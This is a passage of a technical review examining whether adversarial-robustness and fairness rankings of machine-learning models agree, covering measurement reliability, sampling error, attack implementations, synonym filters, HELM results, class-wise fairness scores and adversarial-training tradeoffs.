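Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted Campbell and Fiske's test to 56 benchmarks and 53 language models and found similar problems. For example, a model's accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, correlates more strongly with its rank on reasoning benchmarks than with its rank on other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). By the same calculation, robustness under the fast gradient sign method correlates more strongly with fairness than with other measures of robustness, by 0.39, although seven models are too few for a useful confidence interval.

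Desai and colleagues also found that a shared method can make benchmarks agree even when they are supposed to measure different things. Two benchmarks with the same answer format tended to rank models alike, and format predicted agreement better than subject did. The seven models showed the opposite pattern, since gradient RIFair's robustness and fairness rankings correlate at only 0.32 even though the same attack produced both. This may be because the attack searches for both failures at once. If it can easily split a model's pairs, it may do little to make the person's own prediction wrong.

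### Correcting for unreliable measures

A measure's *reliability* is the correlation it would have with an independent repeat of itself. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), a study of ergonomic assessments, explains that Campbell and Fiske expected these correlations to be the highest in the table. Li and colleagues do not report repeat runs for the seven models, so the reliabilities of their measures are unknown. The agreement between two attacks on the same property is the nearest substitute.

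Reliability matters because noise alone lowers the correlation between two rankings. Charles Spearman, who also devised the rank correlation, gave a formula that corrects for this:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

If robustness and fairness put all models in the same order, the measured rankings, with reliabilities of 0.50 and 0.86, would still correlate at only about √(0.50 × 0.86) ≈ 0.65. The four correlations between robustness and fairness in the table average 0.61. Dividing by 0.65 gives a corrected correlation of 0.93, so unreliable measures could account for nearly all of the disagreement. Without Wide and Deep, the corrected correlation is 1.00.

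The correction is rough. It assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated, which fails when one attack produces both. Applied to the 0.96 alone, it gives an impossible correlation of 1.47. The reliability of 0.50 is a guess from seven models, and by a standard approximation the true value could be anywhere from about −0.41 to 0.91. The correction also treats every difference between two attacks as error, though some may arise because the attacks make different kinds of changes. If both reliabilities were 0.9, the corrected correlation would be 0.67, which is low enough that the two properties could really differ.

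### How much chance could explain

Even a perfect attack gives a noisy rate if the tester tries it on too few inputs. The standard error of a rate p measured on n independent inputs is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The four language encoders have fairness resistance rates of about 0.974, and the best and worst differ by 0.005 under ADF and 0.006 under MAFT. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error is 0.005 for a single rate and about 0.007 for the difference between two models. If one model were truly 0.005 fairer than another, it would score lower in about one test in four. A tester would need roughly 7,800 pairs per model for a difference of 0.005 to be statistically significant.

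Li and colleagues do not say how many pairs they attacked in this comparison. The only sample size they report is 1,000 training texts, for a separate retraining experiment.

Testing every model on the same pairs reduces the effect of chance, because no model gets an easier sample than another, but it would not be enough to separate BERT from DeBERTa-v3 here. On 1,000 pairs, ADF's rates of 0.977 for BERT and 0.972 for DeBERTa-v3 mean 23 and 28 failures. The evidence for a difference would be strongest if DeBERTa-v3 failed on the same 23 pairs as BERT and on 5 more. Even then, if the two models were equally fair, the chance that all five extra failures would fall on the same model is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%, which is above the usual 5% threshold.

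The published fairness ranking also depends on rounding. Li and colleagues' overall ranking places DistilBERT third and DeBERTa-v3 fourth, although it lists both at 0.972. MAFT and ADF produce different orders for the last two places.

The robustness rates are further apart, from 0.700 to 0.717, but rates near 0.7 are noisier. With 1,000 texts, the difference between the best and worst model would be less than one standard error. The data are therefore compatible with four encoders that are equally robust and equally fair. In that case both rankings would be random, and they would differ 23 times out of 24.

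Chance could also have helped Wide and Deep rank second on robustness. Its robustness attack rate under Gradient RIFair was 31.34%, close to the seven-model average of 31.56%. If BERT's rate was near the 26.62% it had under the fast gradient sign method, the five models behind Wide and Deep averaged about 32.6%, only 1.3 percentage points higher than Wide and Deep. With 1,000 inputs per model, the standard error of a difference between two such rates is 2.1 points. A rerun could easily have moved Wide and Deep down several places, and each place would have raised the correlation with fairness.

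### How far robustness rankings can move

A correlation of 0.50 between two robustness rankings is low, and rankings from better attacks can agree much more closely. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, tested 30 image classifiers with two strong sets of attacks, AutoAttack (the standard set of four) and a larger set they assembled. When both could change each pixel by the same small amount, they produced identical rankings of the ten models for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For the 20 CIFAR-10 models, the rank correlation was above 0.99.

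The rankings changed far more when the researchers changed which perturbations they allowed. They used four kinds of limit:

- **ℓ∞** limits the change to any single value, such as the brightness of a pixel.
- **ℓ2** limits the overall size of the change, measured like a distance in space.
- **ℓ1** limits the sum of all the changes.
- **ℓ0** limits how many values change, but not by how much.

For each kind of limit, Scionis and colleagues scored every model over the whole range of perturbation sizes. Their published scores for the 20 CIFAR-10 models give these rank correlations:

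| Robustness rankings compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| ℓ1 and ℓ2 | 0.93 |
| ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 0.05 |
| ℓ1 and ℓ∞ | −0.01 |
| ℓ0 and ℓ∞ | −0.36 |

All four rankings measure robustness under strong attacks, yet some pairs of them agree less than any pair of the seven-model rankings. The model that ranked first under ℓ∞ ranked sixteenth under ℓ2. So if the attacks behind a robustness score and a fairness score were allowed different changes, a disagreement between the scores is weak evidence that the two properties differ.

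Much of the disagreement between the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ rankings comes from how the models were trained. Twelve of the 20 CIFAR-10 models were trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, and the rest against other kinds or several at once. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.05 across all 20 models and 0.46 among those twelve. All ten ImageNet models were trained against ℓ∞ attacks, and for them the correlation is 0.90. So the choice of models can decide whether two measures seem to agree. None of the published comparisons between robustness and individual fairness controls for this, and mixing text models with tabular models, as the seven-model experiment did, could have a similar effect.

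The rankings also depend on the size of the perturbation. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 limit, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places. At the usual limit, a model trained only against ℓ∞ attacks classified 70.3% of images correctly under attack, compared with 58.9% for a model trained against three kinds of attack. The second model did better at larger limits and scored slightly higher over the whole range (60.4 to 59.5). A table with one attack rate per model does not show such changes in order.

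The same attack can give different results in different software. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 attack implementations by how close each came to the best result any of them achieved. Auto Projected Gradient Descent, which Li and colleagues used in the first version of their paper, scored 90.9% in one code library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss function. A tester who used the weaker implementation would overestimate every model's robustness, probably by an amount that varies from model to model.

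Measures that don't use attacks also have settings that can change their results. Shah and colleagues compute a robustness score from a model's confidence in the correct answer. For 17 CIFAR-10 models, the score had a correlation of 0.66 with the accuracies under attack listed on a public leaderboard. Tuning one parameter that controls how sharply the score distinguishes confident from uncertain predictions raised the correlation to 0.87 for the same models.

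Unequal numbers of attempts can also distort the comparison of the four encoders. Joint resistance to black-box RIFair ranges from 0.574 to 0.605, but it was at least 0.686 for every model in the runs aimed at a single kind of failure. The lower figures must therefore combine several runs, presumably one for each of the three targets. If TextFooler, MAFT and ADF had only one run each, part of RIFair's higher success rate comes from extra attempts.

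### When an edit changes the meaning

A weak attack makes a model look better than it is. An attack can also make a model look worse than it is if its edits change the correct answer, because the tester then counts a failure when the model correctly changes its answer to match.

Li and colleagues tested how much this matters by running RIFair on the Adult dataset with two synonym filters. One was their usual entailment filter, and the other used *cosine similarity*, which compares the lists of numbers that a language model assigns to two words or sentences. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers, whether or not they mean the same thing. Both filters used a cut-off of 0.8.

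| | Entailment filter | Cosine filter |
|---|---|---|
| Joint resistance rate | 0.694 | 0.513 |
| Cosine similarity of the edited texts | 0.967 | 0.955 |
| Entailment score of the edited texts | 0.978 | 0.330 |
| Language model's rating of meaning, out of 5 | 4.60 | 3.42 |

With the cosine filter, the models appear much less reliable, but the edited texts often differ in meaning from the originals. For example, the filter accepts "Guangzhou" as a replacement for "China" but rejects "Kampuchea" for "Cambodia", even though both names refer to the same country.

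The fall of 18 percentage points does not measure how many failures were illegitimate, because the cosine filter also admits harmless edits that the entailment filter blocks, and more candidates make an attack stronger. A change in meaning also does not always change the correct answer. For example, replacing "China" with "Guangzhou", a Chinese city, in a description of where someone is from does not alter that person's income. People would have to relabel the edited texts to separate the two effects.

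The evidence that the entailment filter works is also partly circular. The same model chose the edits and produced the entailment scores, so the scores were almost bound to be high. The ratings came from Qwen2.5, the same family of models that proposed the synonyms. An edit can also preserve the meaning but produce a text that nobody would write. In one published example, a woman is "28 years of age years old", and in another she works "Forty Hours hours per week".

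The choice of filter also affects the ranking. With the entailment filter, the four encoders' joint resistance rates are within 1.3 percentage points, and DeBERTa-v3 ties with DistilBERT for last place. With the cosine filter, the range grows to 8.9 points, and DeBERTa-v3 is clearly last. DeBERTa-v3 gains more than any other encoder from the stricter entailment filter, although RoBERTa gains almost as much. This fits the suspicion that DeBERTa-v3 benefits from a filter built on the same kind of model, but it's far from proof.

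### Identical or separate edits

Black-box RIFair can word the two texts in a pair differently, which changes what its fairness score measures. If a bank's loan model never sees gender, identical edits to a woman's record and her male counterpart's always produce the same decision for both. But if a tester writes "vehicle" only in the man's record, his score may fall below the cut-off while hers stays above it. The test counts this as unfairness, even though the model never sees gender. This is a real failure of robustness rather than fairness, because the choice of synonym should not decide a loan.

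A fairness test with separate edits will therefore tend to rank models by robustness, at least in part, and the two rankings will look more alike than they should. Identical edits remove this effect. Li and colleagues ran RIFair both ways and reported how often it produced each kind of failure when aiming for it:

| Model | Right but different: separate | Right but different: identical | Wrong but same: separate | Wrong but same: identical | Wrong and different: separate | Wrong and different: identical |
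|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 17.6% | 7.9% | 26.0% | 23.3% | 20.1% | 6.2% |
| RoBERTa | 18.6% | 7.6% | 25.5% | 23.5% | 19.9% | 5.5% |
| DistilBERT | 20.0% | 7.4% | 26.3% | 23.8% | 21.3% | 5.8% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 15.9% | 8.5% | 20.9% | 17.5% | 16.5% | 8.3% |
| Average | 18.0% | 7.9% | 24.7% | 22.0% | 19.5% | 6.5% |

Separate edits more than double the "right but different" failures and triple the "wrong and different" ones, but add little to "wrong but same". Li and colleagues are right that identical edits miss failures, but most of the additional unequal pairs show only that the model reacts to wording, not that it reacts to race or gender.

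Using identical edits instead of separate ones also reverses the order of the models. With separate edits, DeBERTa-v3 has the fewest "right but different" failures, followed by BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. The identical-edit rates differ by only 1.1 points, which chance could easily produce with 1,000 pairs, but they don't support the earlier impression that DeBERTa-v3 is the fairest of the four.

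The other two kinds of failure separate DeBERTa-v3 from the other models more clearly. With identical edits, it has the fewest "wrong but same" failures (17.5%, against at least 23.3% for the others) and the most "wrong and different" failures (8.3%, against at most 6.2%). With 1,000 pairs, the first gap would be more than three standard errors and the second about two to two and a half, depending on the model. Compared with the other models, an edit that hurts DeBERTa-v3 seems less likely to flip both predictions and more likely to flip only one.

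This is the best evidence in either experiment that a model can be more robust than its rivals and also less fair, for reasons other than a weak attack or differently worded texts. It is not conclusive, because the published figures don't show how many failures the separate runs share. If an input counts as a robustness failure when either of the two "wrong" attacks succeeds, DeBERTa-v3's failure rate is between 17.5% and 25.8%, and BERT's is between 23.3% and 29.5%. If a pair counts as a fairness failure when either of the two "different" attacks succeeds, the rate is between 8.5% and 16.8% for DeBERTa-v3 and between 7.9% and 14.1% for BERT. The two models' ranges overlap on both properties, so the models could still rank in the same order on both.

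## How the definition of fairness changes the ranking

Li and colleagues count a fairness failure when a person and a counterpart get different predictions. Other researchers use "fairness" for quite different scores, and the choice of score can determine whether the fairness and robustness rankings agree.

The invented models A and B, each tested on 100 pairs, show how the definition of fairness can change the ranking. Model B is more robust, with 10 wrong answers to A's 40. If fairness means equal predictions, A is fairer, with 95 equal pairs to B's 80. But if fairness means that the person and the counterpart both get the right answer, only the "right and same" pairs count, and B is fairer, with 80 to A's 58. The robustness and fairness rankings therefore disagree under the first definition and agree under the second, although the predictions do not change.

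### Accuracy after demographic edits

Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), used a score close to the second definition. They tested 30 language models from 12 organisations on 16 core tasks, including question answering and toxicity detection. To measure robustness, they made harmless edits to each text, such as misspellings and changes of capitalisation. To measure fairness, they rewrote the text in African American English or swapped race and gender terms. In both cases, they kept the model's worst result. They did not search for adversarial edits, which would have taken too many queries.

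Liang and colleagues found that accuracy, robustness and fairness were very strongly correlated on every task, and OpenAI's text-davinci-002 ranked first on all three. They attributed the correlations partly to how they measured robustness and fairness, but the link between fairness and accuracy still surprised them.

Simple arithmetic explains much of it. If the worst case includes the original text, then

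robustness score = accuracy × share of right answers that survive the harmless edits

fairness score = accuracy × share of right answers that survive the demographic edits

Accuracy appears in both formulas, so it can swamp everything else. Here are three more invented models:

| Model | Accuracy | Right answers that survive harmless edits | Right answers that survive demographic edits | Robustness score | Fairness score |
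|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 85% | 95% | 68% | 76% |
| Y | 60% | 90% | 90% | 54% | 54% |
| Z | 40% | 95% | 85% | 38% | 34% |

The two survival shares rank the models in opposite orders (ρ = −1), but the two scores rank them in the same order (ρ = 1).

The real models had a similar spread. On question answering, the edits typically lowered a model's accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, while the gap between models could be much larger. On TruthfulQA, for example, text-davinci-002 was about 26 points more accurate than the next-best model.

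The order changed more easily when two models were about equally accurate. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the best continuation of a text, Cohere's largest model scored 81.1% and TNLG v2, from Microsoft and NVIDIA, scored 79.9%. After the demographic edits, Cohere's model fell to about 66% and TNLG v2 to 67.8%. Dividing each model's score after the edits by its original score removes the effect of general ability. By that measure, TNLG v2 kept about 85% of its right answers and Cohere's model about 81%.

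HELM's fairness score is still useful for choosing a model for speakers of African American English, who need right answers more than a small gap between groups. But a high score doesn't show that a model serves two groups equally well. When Liang and colleagues compared real tweets by dialect, Meta's OPT-175B predicted the text best of all the models, yet it needed 2.114 bits per byte for African American English and 1.506 for White English (fewer bits mean better predictions).

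### Stereotypes instead of accuracy

Liang and colleagues also measured bias in ways that don't reward right answers. One measure compares the balance of male and female words in a model's text with an even split. If the text has five male words and two female ones, the score is |5/7 − 1/2|, or about 0.21, and an even split scores 0. Models with better fairness scores tended to have worse scores on this measure, with an average correlation above 0.5 across tasks. Ranking the 30 models by gender balance would therefore tend to reverse HELM's fairness ranking.

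The contrast is sharper on BBQ, the social-bias benchmark. Some of its questions are ambiguous. For example, a passage might mention an old man and a young man, followed by a question about which one forgot his password, and the correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. Other versions of the questions supply the missing information.

Only three of the models answered more than 40% of BBQ questions correctly: text-davinci-002 (89.5%), T0++ (48.4%) and TNLG v2 (44.9%). They were also the only models whose answers to ambiguous questions leaned towards social stereotypes. The lean was strongest in text-davinci-002, which ranked first on robustness and fairness.

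If accuracy were unrelated to the direction of the lean, the chance of these two groups of three matching exactly would be well below 1 in 1,000. However, this doesn't show that the less accurate models are fair. BBQ offers three answers to each question, so guessing gets about 33%, and a model that barely follows the question can hardly apply a stereotype to it. T5, the least accurate model, had one of the strongest leans in the opposite direction, which probably reflects a quirk in how it picks answers rather than fairer treatment of old men.

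The pattern also depended on the type of question. When the text supplied the answer, every model leaned against the stereotype, and the three most accurate models were in the middle of the range.

### Newer language models

HELM's models date from 2022 or earlier. More recent evaluations also use several definitions of fairness, and the results vary just as much.

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues had 18 language models grade call-centre agents and counted how often a verdict changed when they altered a detail that should not matter. A model can do well on this measure by being consistently wrong. Accuracy ranged from 66% to 94%, and the researchers concluded that fairness did not track accuracy, although larger and more strongly aligned models were usually fairer. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was almost exactly average, at 82%, but its share of changed verdicts was towards the high end of the range.

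Of the details tested, information about an agent's past performance had the largest effect, changing up to 16.4% of verdicts. A ranking by average flip rate therefore partly measures how easily an agent's record sways a model.

*Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports far higher failure rates because it compares whole answers. It counts a failure when the text similarity between a model's answers to two paired prompts falls below 0.9. At that cut-off, GPT-4o mini failed on 75% of 10,858 pairs, Mistral-7B on 88% and Llama 2 on 92%. Lower cut-offs gave fewer failures.

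The models and prompts differ from those in the call-centre study, so the two sets of rates are not directly comparable. Two answers can give the same advice in different words. A similarity test counts the difference in wording as unfair, so it will penalise a model that varies its phrasing, even if the model never treats anyone worse.

*Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026) gives robustness and fairness scores for Gemma-1.1-7B, a small language model from Google, and for five *pruned* versions of it, from which the researchers removed some of the weights to save computing power. SparseGPT and Wanda are two methods for choosing which weights to remove. The labels 4:8 and 2:4 mean that the method removed four weights from every eight, or two from every four. Higher scores are better:

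| Model | Robustness | Place | Fairness | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.90% | 1 | 44.73% | 2 |
| 4:8 SparseGPT | 65.20% | 2 | 32.66% | 4 |
| Unstructured Wanda | 64.41% | 3 | 29.82% | 5 |
| Unstructured SparseGPT | 63.84% | 4 | 38.43% | 3 |
| 4:8 Wanda | 63.57% | 5 | 54.50% | 1 |
| 2:4 SparseGPT | 61.82% | 6 | 24.43% | 6 |

The rank correlation between robustness and fairness is 0.26. One model causes most of the disagreement, as with the seven networks that Li and colleagues tested. The 4:8 Wanda version ranks fifth on robustness and first on fairness. Without it, the correlation rises to 0.70.

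This is weak evidence about robustness and individual fairness. With six models, ρ has to reach about 0.89 to be significant, and four of the six are within 1.7 percentage points of each other on robustness. The fairness score also covers bias and discrimination between demographic groups in general, not only whether a model treats a person and a counterpart equally. Still, the fairness scores span 30 points and the robustness scores only 7, so pruning seems to have affected whatever the fairness tests measure much more than it affected robustness. Oddly, removing half the weights raised the fairness score by almost 10 points, and it's worth checking whether the pruned model became fairer or just answered differently.

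### Gaps between classes

Shah and colleagues credit Benz and co-authors (2021) with first documenting class-wise unfairness, meaning unequal robustness across labels, in adversarially trained image models. In these models, accuracy under attack can differ by more than 30 percentage points between classes.

Their GF-Score measures these differences without running an attack. For each image, it takes the model's confidence in the right class, subtracts its highest confidence in any other class, and multiplies the difference by √(π/2), or about 1.25. A misclassified image scores 0. If the model gives "cat" a confidence of 0.8 and "dog" 0.3, a cat image scores about 0.63. The score is a certified bound, so no change to the image with an ℓ2 size below it can alter the prediction.

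Shah and colleagues average these scores within each class, where an earlier method averaged them over all images, to show which classes a model is weak on. They applied this to 17 models for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet, all from a public leaderboard of robust models. On CIFAR-10, cats were the weakest class for 13 models and dogs for the other four. The models were trained in many different ways, so the researchers suspect that the cause is the images themselves, since cats and dogs look alike.

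Their conclusion that more robust models are less fair holds for the gap between classes but not for the Gini coefficient. The table adds a third measure of fairness and a second measure of robustness for the same 17 CIFAR-10 models. A positive correlation means that the more robust models are also the fairer ones:

| Measure of fairness | Correlation with the certified score | Correlation with accuracy under attack |
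|---|---|---|
| Smallest gap between the best and worst class | −0.90 | −0.60 |
| Lowest Gini coefficient | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Highest score for the worst class | 0.93 | 0.74 |

More robust models are also fairer when fairness is measured by the score of the worst class. All the correlations are weaker when robustness is measured by accuracy under the leaderboard's attacks instead of the certified score, probably because the certified score and the fairness measures are computed from the same confidence values. Augustin2020 ranks second by the certified score but thirteenth by accuracy under attack.

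Augustin2020 also shows the problem with relying on the gap. It has the largest gap of the 17 models, with certified scores from 0.218 for cats to 0.652 for automobiles. Wu2020 has the smallest, from 0.047 for dogs to 0.158 for its best class, and the researchers call it the "most fair". But Augustin2020's worst class scores higher than Wu2020's best, so switching to Wu2020 would narrow the gap while making every class less secure.

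The gaps are also uncertain. With 1,000 images per class, the paper's formula guarantees each gap only to within about 0.14, which is more than Wu2020's gap of 0.11. The formula is deliberately conservative, so the real errors are probably much smaller, but the guarantee doesn't establish the order of models with similar gaps.

To combine robustness and equality in one ranking, Shah and colleagues subtract half the gap from each model's average score. They say that the rankings "shift substantially". Augustin2020 drops from second to fifth, and Wu2020 rises from sixteenth to fourteenth. Engstrom2019 moves the most, falling four places from thirteenth to last. But the old and new rankings have a correlation of 0.93, so the order stays mostly the same. The size of the penalty is also a choice, and subtracting the whole gap instead of half would lift Wu2020 to about the middle of the table.

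On ImageNet, the penalty doesn't change the order. With 1,000 classes, every model has at least one class with a score near zero, and two models have a class whose score rounds to 0.000. The gap is therefore close to the best class's score, and it ranges only from 1.13 to 1.23. The more robust ImageNet models again have larger gaps but lower Gini coefficients.

These are all class-wise results, so they are not evidence about individual fairness.

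### Comparing records is not comparing models

A study can also use the right definition of fairness and still say nothing about rankings, because it compares records within a model. Antonucci, Rossetto and Duvnjak (2025), in *On the Correlation Between Individual Fairness and Predictive Accuracy in Probabilistic Models*, trained Bayesian networks, which represent how variables depend on one another, on 14 datasets about people. For every test record, they tried all the other values of the sensitive attributes and noted the largest change in the predicted probability:

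change = max over a′ of |P(y | a′, z) − P(y | a, z)|

Here a is the person's own set of sensitive attributes, a′ is any alternative set, z is the person's other features, and y is one of the two possible outcomes. In the loan example, the woman scores 0.56 and her counterpart scores 0.53, so the change for her record is 0.03.

They then sorted the records by this change and compared accuracy across the groups. On the Adult census data, the network was about 84% accurate overall, and its accuracy fell clearly as the change grew. The other datasets showed the same trend, though less clearly where the networks predicted poorly. For eight of the 14 datasets, the networks had learned not to use the sensitive attributes at all, so the researchers had to retrain them with forced links between the outcome and every feature before they could make the comparison.

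Part of the trend may come from uncertainty alone. The same shift in log-odds moves a probability near 0.50 further than one near 0.95, and predictions near 0.50 are also the most likely to be wrong. The model would therefore be less accurate on unstable records even if it relied on the attribute equally for everyone.

Antonucci and colleagues suggest using an ordinary model for the stable records and a fairness-constrained one for the rest. That is a sensible use of a correlation between records, but it would be a mistake to infer that fairer *models* are more accurate. In this invented example, a record counts as stable if no change of sensitive attributes alters its prediction:

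| Model | Stable records | Accuracy on stable records | Accuracy on the rest | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 80% | 75% | 55% | 71% |
| N | 40% | 95% | 80% | 86% |

Each model is more accurate on its stable records than on its unstable ones, as in the study. But M, the fairer model, is less accurate overall than N.

The experiment by Antonucci and colleagues does not test robustness to typos or small numerical changes either. They use "robustness" to mean stability when the sensitive attributes change, which Li and colleagues measure as fairness. The paper never ranks one model against another, but a reader who searched only for "robustness" and "fairness" could easily mistake it for evidence that robust models are fair.

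## Whether training for one property improves the other

The comparisons so far rank finished models, but a developer who wants to improve a single model needs to know whether training it to be more robust will also make it fairer, and vice versa. Researchers have reported both that training for one property can improve the other and that it can make the other worse.

The standard way to make a model robust is *adversarial training*. Before each update, an attack searches for the allowed perturbation that most increases the loss on a training example. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed example. The goal is to find the weights that minimise

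average over (x, y) of [max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ), y)]

where S is again the set of allowed perturbations. Mou, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness is essential for robustness*, note that many researchers consider this the most effective defence against adversarial attacks. The formula compares each prediction with the true label and never with a counterpart's prediction. Any gain in individual fairness is therefore a by-product, unless the developer puts the counterpart into S.

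### How equal error rates can make a model easier to attack

Tran and colleagues argue that making a model fairer can make it less robust. They define fairness as *accuracy parity*, which requires equal error rates across groups. To enforce it, they add to the training loss a penalty that grows as any group's loss moves away from the overall loss.

The proof covers a simple case. Each input is a single number, the two labels are equally common, and the numbers for each label follow a bell curve, with one curve wider than the other. The model answers "yes" when the input is above a threshold. The labels also serve as the groups, so the proof concerns class-wise fairness.

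Suppose, for example, that the scores of people who would default have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while those of people who would repay have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. An attacker can shift any score by 0.5. The paper's formulas give three different best thresholds:

| Goal | Threshold | Errors on defaulters | Errors on repayers | Average error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
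| Equal error rates | 1.00 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 26.8% |
| Fewest ordinary errors | 1.42 | 7.8% | 21.5% | 23.7% |
| Fewest errors under attack | 1.74 | 4.1% | 26.4% | 23.0% |

Training for fairness lowers the threshold, while training for robustness raises it. This is because equal error rates on two equally large groups put exactly half of all people on each side of the threshold, making it the median. The median has the smallest average distance to the data, so more people are within the attacker's reach. Of the 3.1-point gap between the first two rows under attack, only 1.2 points come from additional ordinary errors. The other 1.9 come from correct predictions that the attacker can now flip.

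Tran and colleagues tested the idea on larger networks, using photographs of faces, pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10. As they raised the fairness penalty, accuracy became more even, but ordinary errors increased and the average distance to the decision boundary fell sharply. They estimated this distance from the gap between the model's two highest class probabilities. *Boundary errors*, which are correct predictions that an attack can flip, were up to 9% higher in the fairer models.

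The size of the conflict can depend on how the models are trained. Mistakes far from the boundary have a very large effect on standard losses, so Tran and colleagues tried the *ramp loss*, which caps the loss on any example at 1. It reduced both the ordinary and the boundary errors of the fairer models. The published version of the paper, *On the Effects of Fairness to Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024), also combined the fairness penalty with adversarial training. Stronger adversarial training made the models more robust at every penalty tested, but it also increased their ordinary errors.

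These results provide little evidence about individual fairness. For the clothing and CIFAR-10 pictures, the groups are the labels, and the same appears to be true for the faces, where the networks classified ethnicity or age. In the loan example, a score that ignores gender gives a woman and her counterpart the same decision at all three thresholds, so the developer can move the threshold to improve robustness without treating the two people in any such pair differently.

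The table also shows the opposite effect, since the most robust threshold has the largest gap between the two error rates. Ma, Wang and Liu (2022), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, found this pattern in image models. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of different sizes, up to 16/255 per pixel value, and then attacked them all with perturbations of one size, at least as large as any used in training. For one network, accuracy under the fast gradient sign method changed as follows:

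| Largest pixel change in training | Cat | Deer | Horse | Ship | Average of all ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 12.0% | 17.5% | 39.9% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| 16/255 | 7.8% | 13.7% | 51.4% | 62.4% | 41.3% |

Stronger training raised the average by 12 points but made the model worse on cats and deer. The variance between classes tripled, and it also rose for the other networks and attacks. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for a linear model with normally distributed data.

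As with GF-Score, the conclusion depends on how one measures inequality. Variance between classes is necessarily small when accuracy is close to zero in every class. Under a stronger, 20-step attack, the same network's average accuracy rose from 3.3% to 23.9%, and the standard deviation between classes rose from about 2.6 to 12.4 points, but the standard deviation divided by the average fell from 0.79 to 0.52. With the test perturbation at 16/255, this ratio fell in eight of the nine combinations of network and attack. The exception is the case in the table, where some classes lost accuracy.

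### Where attacks on fairness and accuracy agree

Chai, Jang and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *On the Alignment between Fairness and Accuracy*: robustness to attacks on accuracy improves robustness to attacks on fairness, and vice versa. They study how much an attack can change group fairness.

In *To be Robust and to be Fair*, Chai and Wang (2023) attacked a model that classified the gender of people in celebrity photographs. Before the attack, the model's true positive rates (the share of actual positives it gets right) for younger and older people differed by 0.03. A small perturbation widened the gap to 0.86.

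Their main fairness attack tries to widen the gap between two groups' average scores. It raises the score of everyone in the group that already scores higher on average and lowers the score of everyone in the other group. An accuracy attack moves each score away from the true label. In the loan example, the two attacks push scores in these directions:

| | Accuracy attack | Fairness attack | Same direction? |
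|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-scoring group, would repay | Down | Up | No |
| Higher-scoring group, would default | Up | Up | Yes |
| Lower-scoring group, would repay | Down | Down | Yes |
| Lower-scoring group, would default | Up | Down | No |

For the two kinds of people marked "yes", training against one attack is also training against the other. The theory has to deal with the remaining two, and it does so by comparing them with similar people in the other group. Take an applicant from the higher-scoring group whom the model correctly approves. Chai and Wang show that

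shift under an accuracy attack ≤ shift of a similar applicant under a fairness attack + sum over steps of √n × α × K × d

The similar applicant is someone from the lower-scoring group whom the model also correctly approves. Here n is the number of features, α is the size of each attack step, d is the distance between the two applicants at that step, and K limits how quickly the model's gradient can change. If training makes the similar applicant's score more stable, the limit on how far the first applicant's score can shift also falls.

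The guarantee is useful only if the last term is small. With 100 features, ten steps of 0.01, K = 1 and a constant distance of 0.5, each step adds 10 × 0.01 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and ten steps add 0.5. The guarantee would then allow an attack to move a score from 0.9 to 0.4 even if the similar applicant's score did not move. Lowering the limit also doesn't prove that the score moves less in practice, so the argument depends heavily on the experiments.

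Chai and Wang's experiments support the claim that training for one property can improve the other. They trained small networks on Adult, COMPAS, German credit records and celebrity photographs. Methods that made a model fairer on clean data did not protect it against the fairness attack without adversarial training. Adversarial training against the accuracy attack did protect it, and combining that training with a fairness method protected it more. A network trained against the fairness attack on Adult also kept more of its accuracy under an accuracy attack.

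Chai and Wang's finding is compatible with that of Tran and colleagues, who changed the level of fairness and measured robustness. Chai and Wang's adversarial training made fairness more stable under attack, which need not make a model fairer before the attack.

### Stable but still unequal

One experiment separates the level of fairness from its stability. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, trained models on Adult and measured the *parity gap*, the share of men whom the model predicts to be high earners minus the share of women. Some models also had a fairness budget, a limit on the squared difference between men's and women's average predicted probabilities on attacked training records. A budget of 0.015 allows a difference of √0.015, or about 12 percentage points. These are the averages for a small neural network over three runs:

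| Training | Balanced accuracy, clean | Balanced accuracy, attacked | Parity gap, clean | Parity gap, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.3% | 62.8% | 18.6 points | 24.2 points |
| Adversarial | 77.5% | 74.2% | 18.3 points | 18.9 points |
| Adversarial with a budget of 0.015 | 74.3% | 71.1% | 10.0 points | 9.6 points |

Adversarial training removed about 90% of the growth in the parity gap under attack but hardly changed the gap on clean records. The budget roughly halved the gap and lowered balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on high earners and the accuracy on everyone else, by about 3 points. Logistic regression showed the same pattern.

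The budget narrowed the gap mostly by making the network predict high incomes for fewer men. On clean records, the share of men predicted to have high incomes fell by 6.4 points, while the share of women rose by 1.8. With adversarial training alone, the network recognised high-earning men more often than high-earning women, by 8.7 points. Adding the budget reversed this difference, and the network recognised high-earning women more often by the same margin.

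Tighter budgets made this reversal larger. At the tightest budget, 0.005, logistic regression had a parity gap of 0.25 points under attack, but its balanced accuracy fell to 59.0%, below the ordinary model's 64.1%. Enforcing one kind of group fairness strictly enough can therefore erase everything gained from adversarial training.

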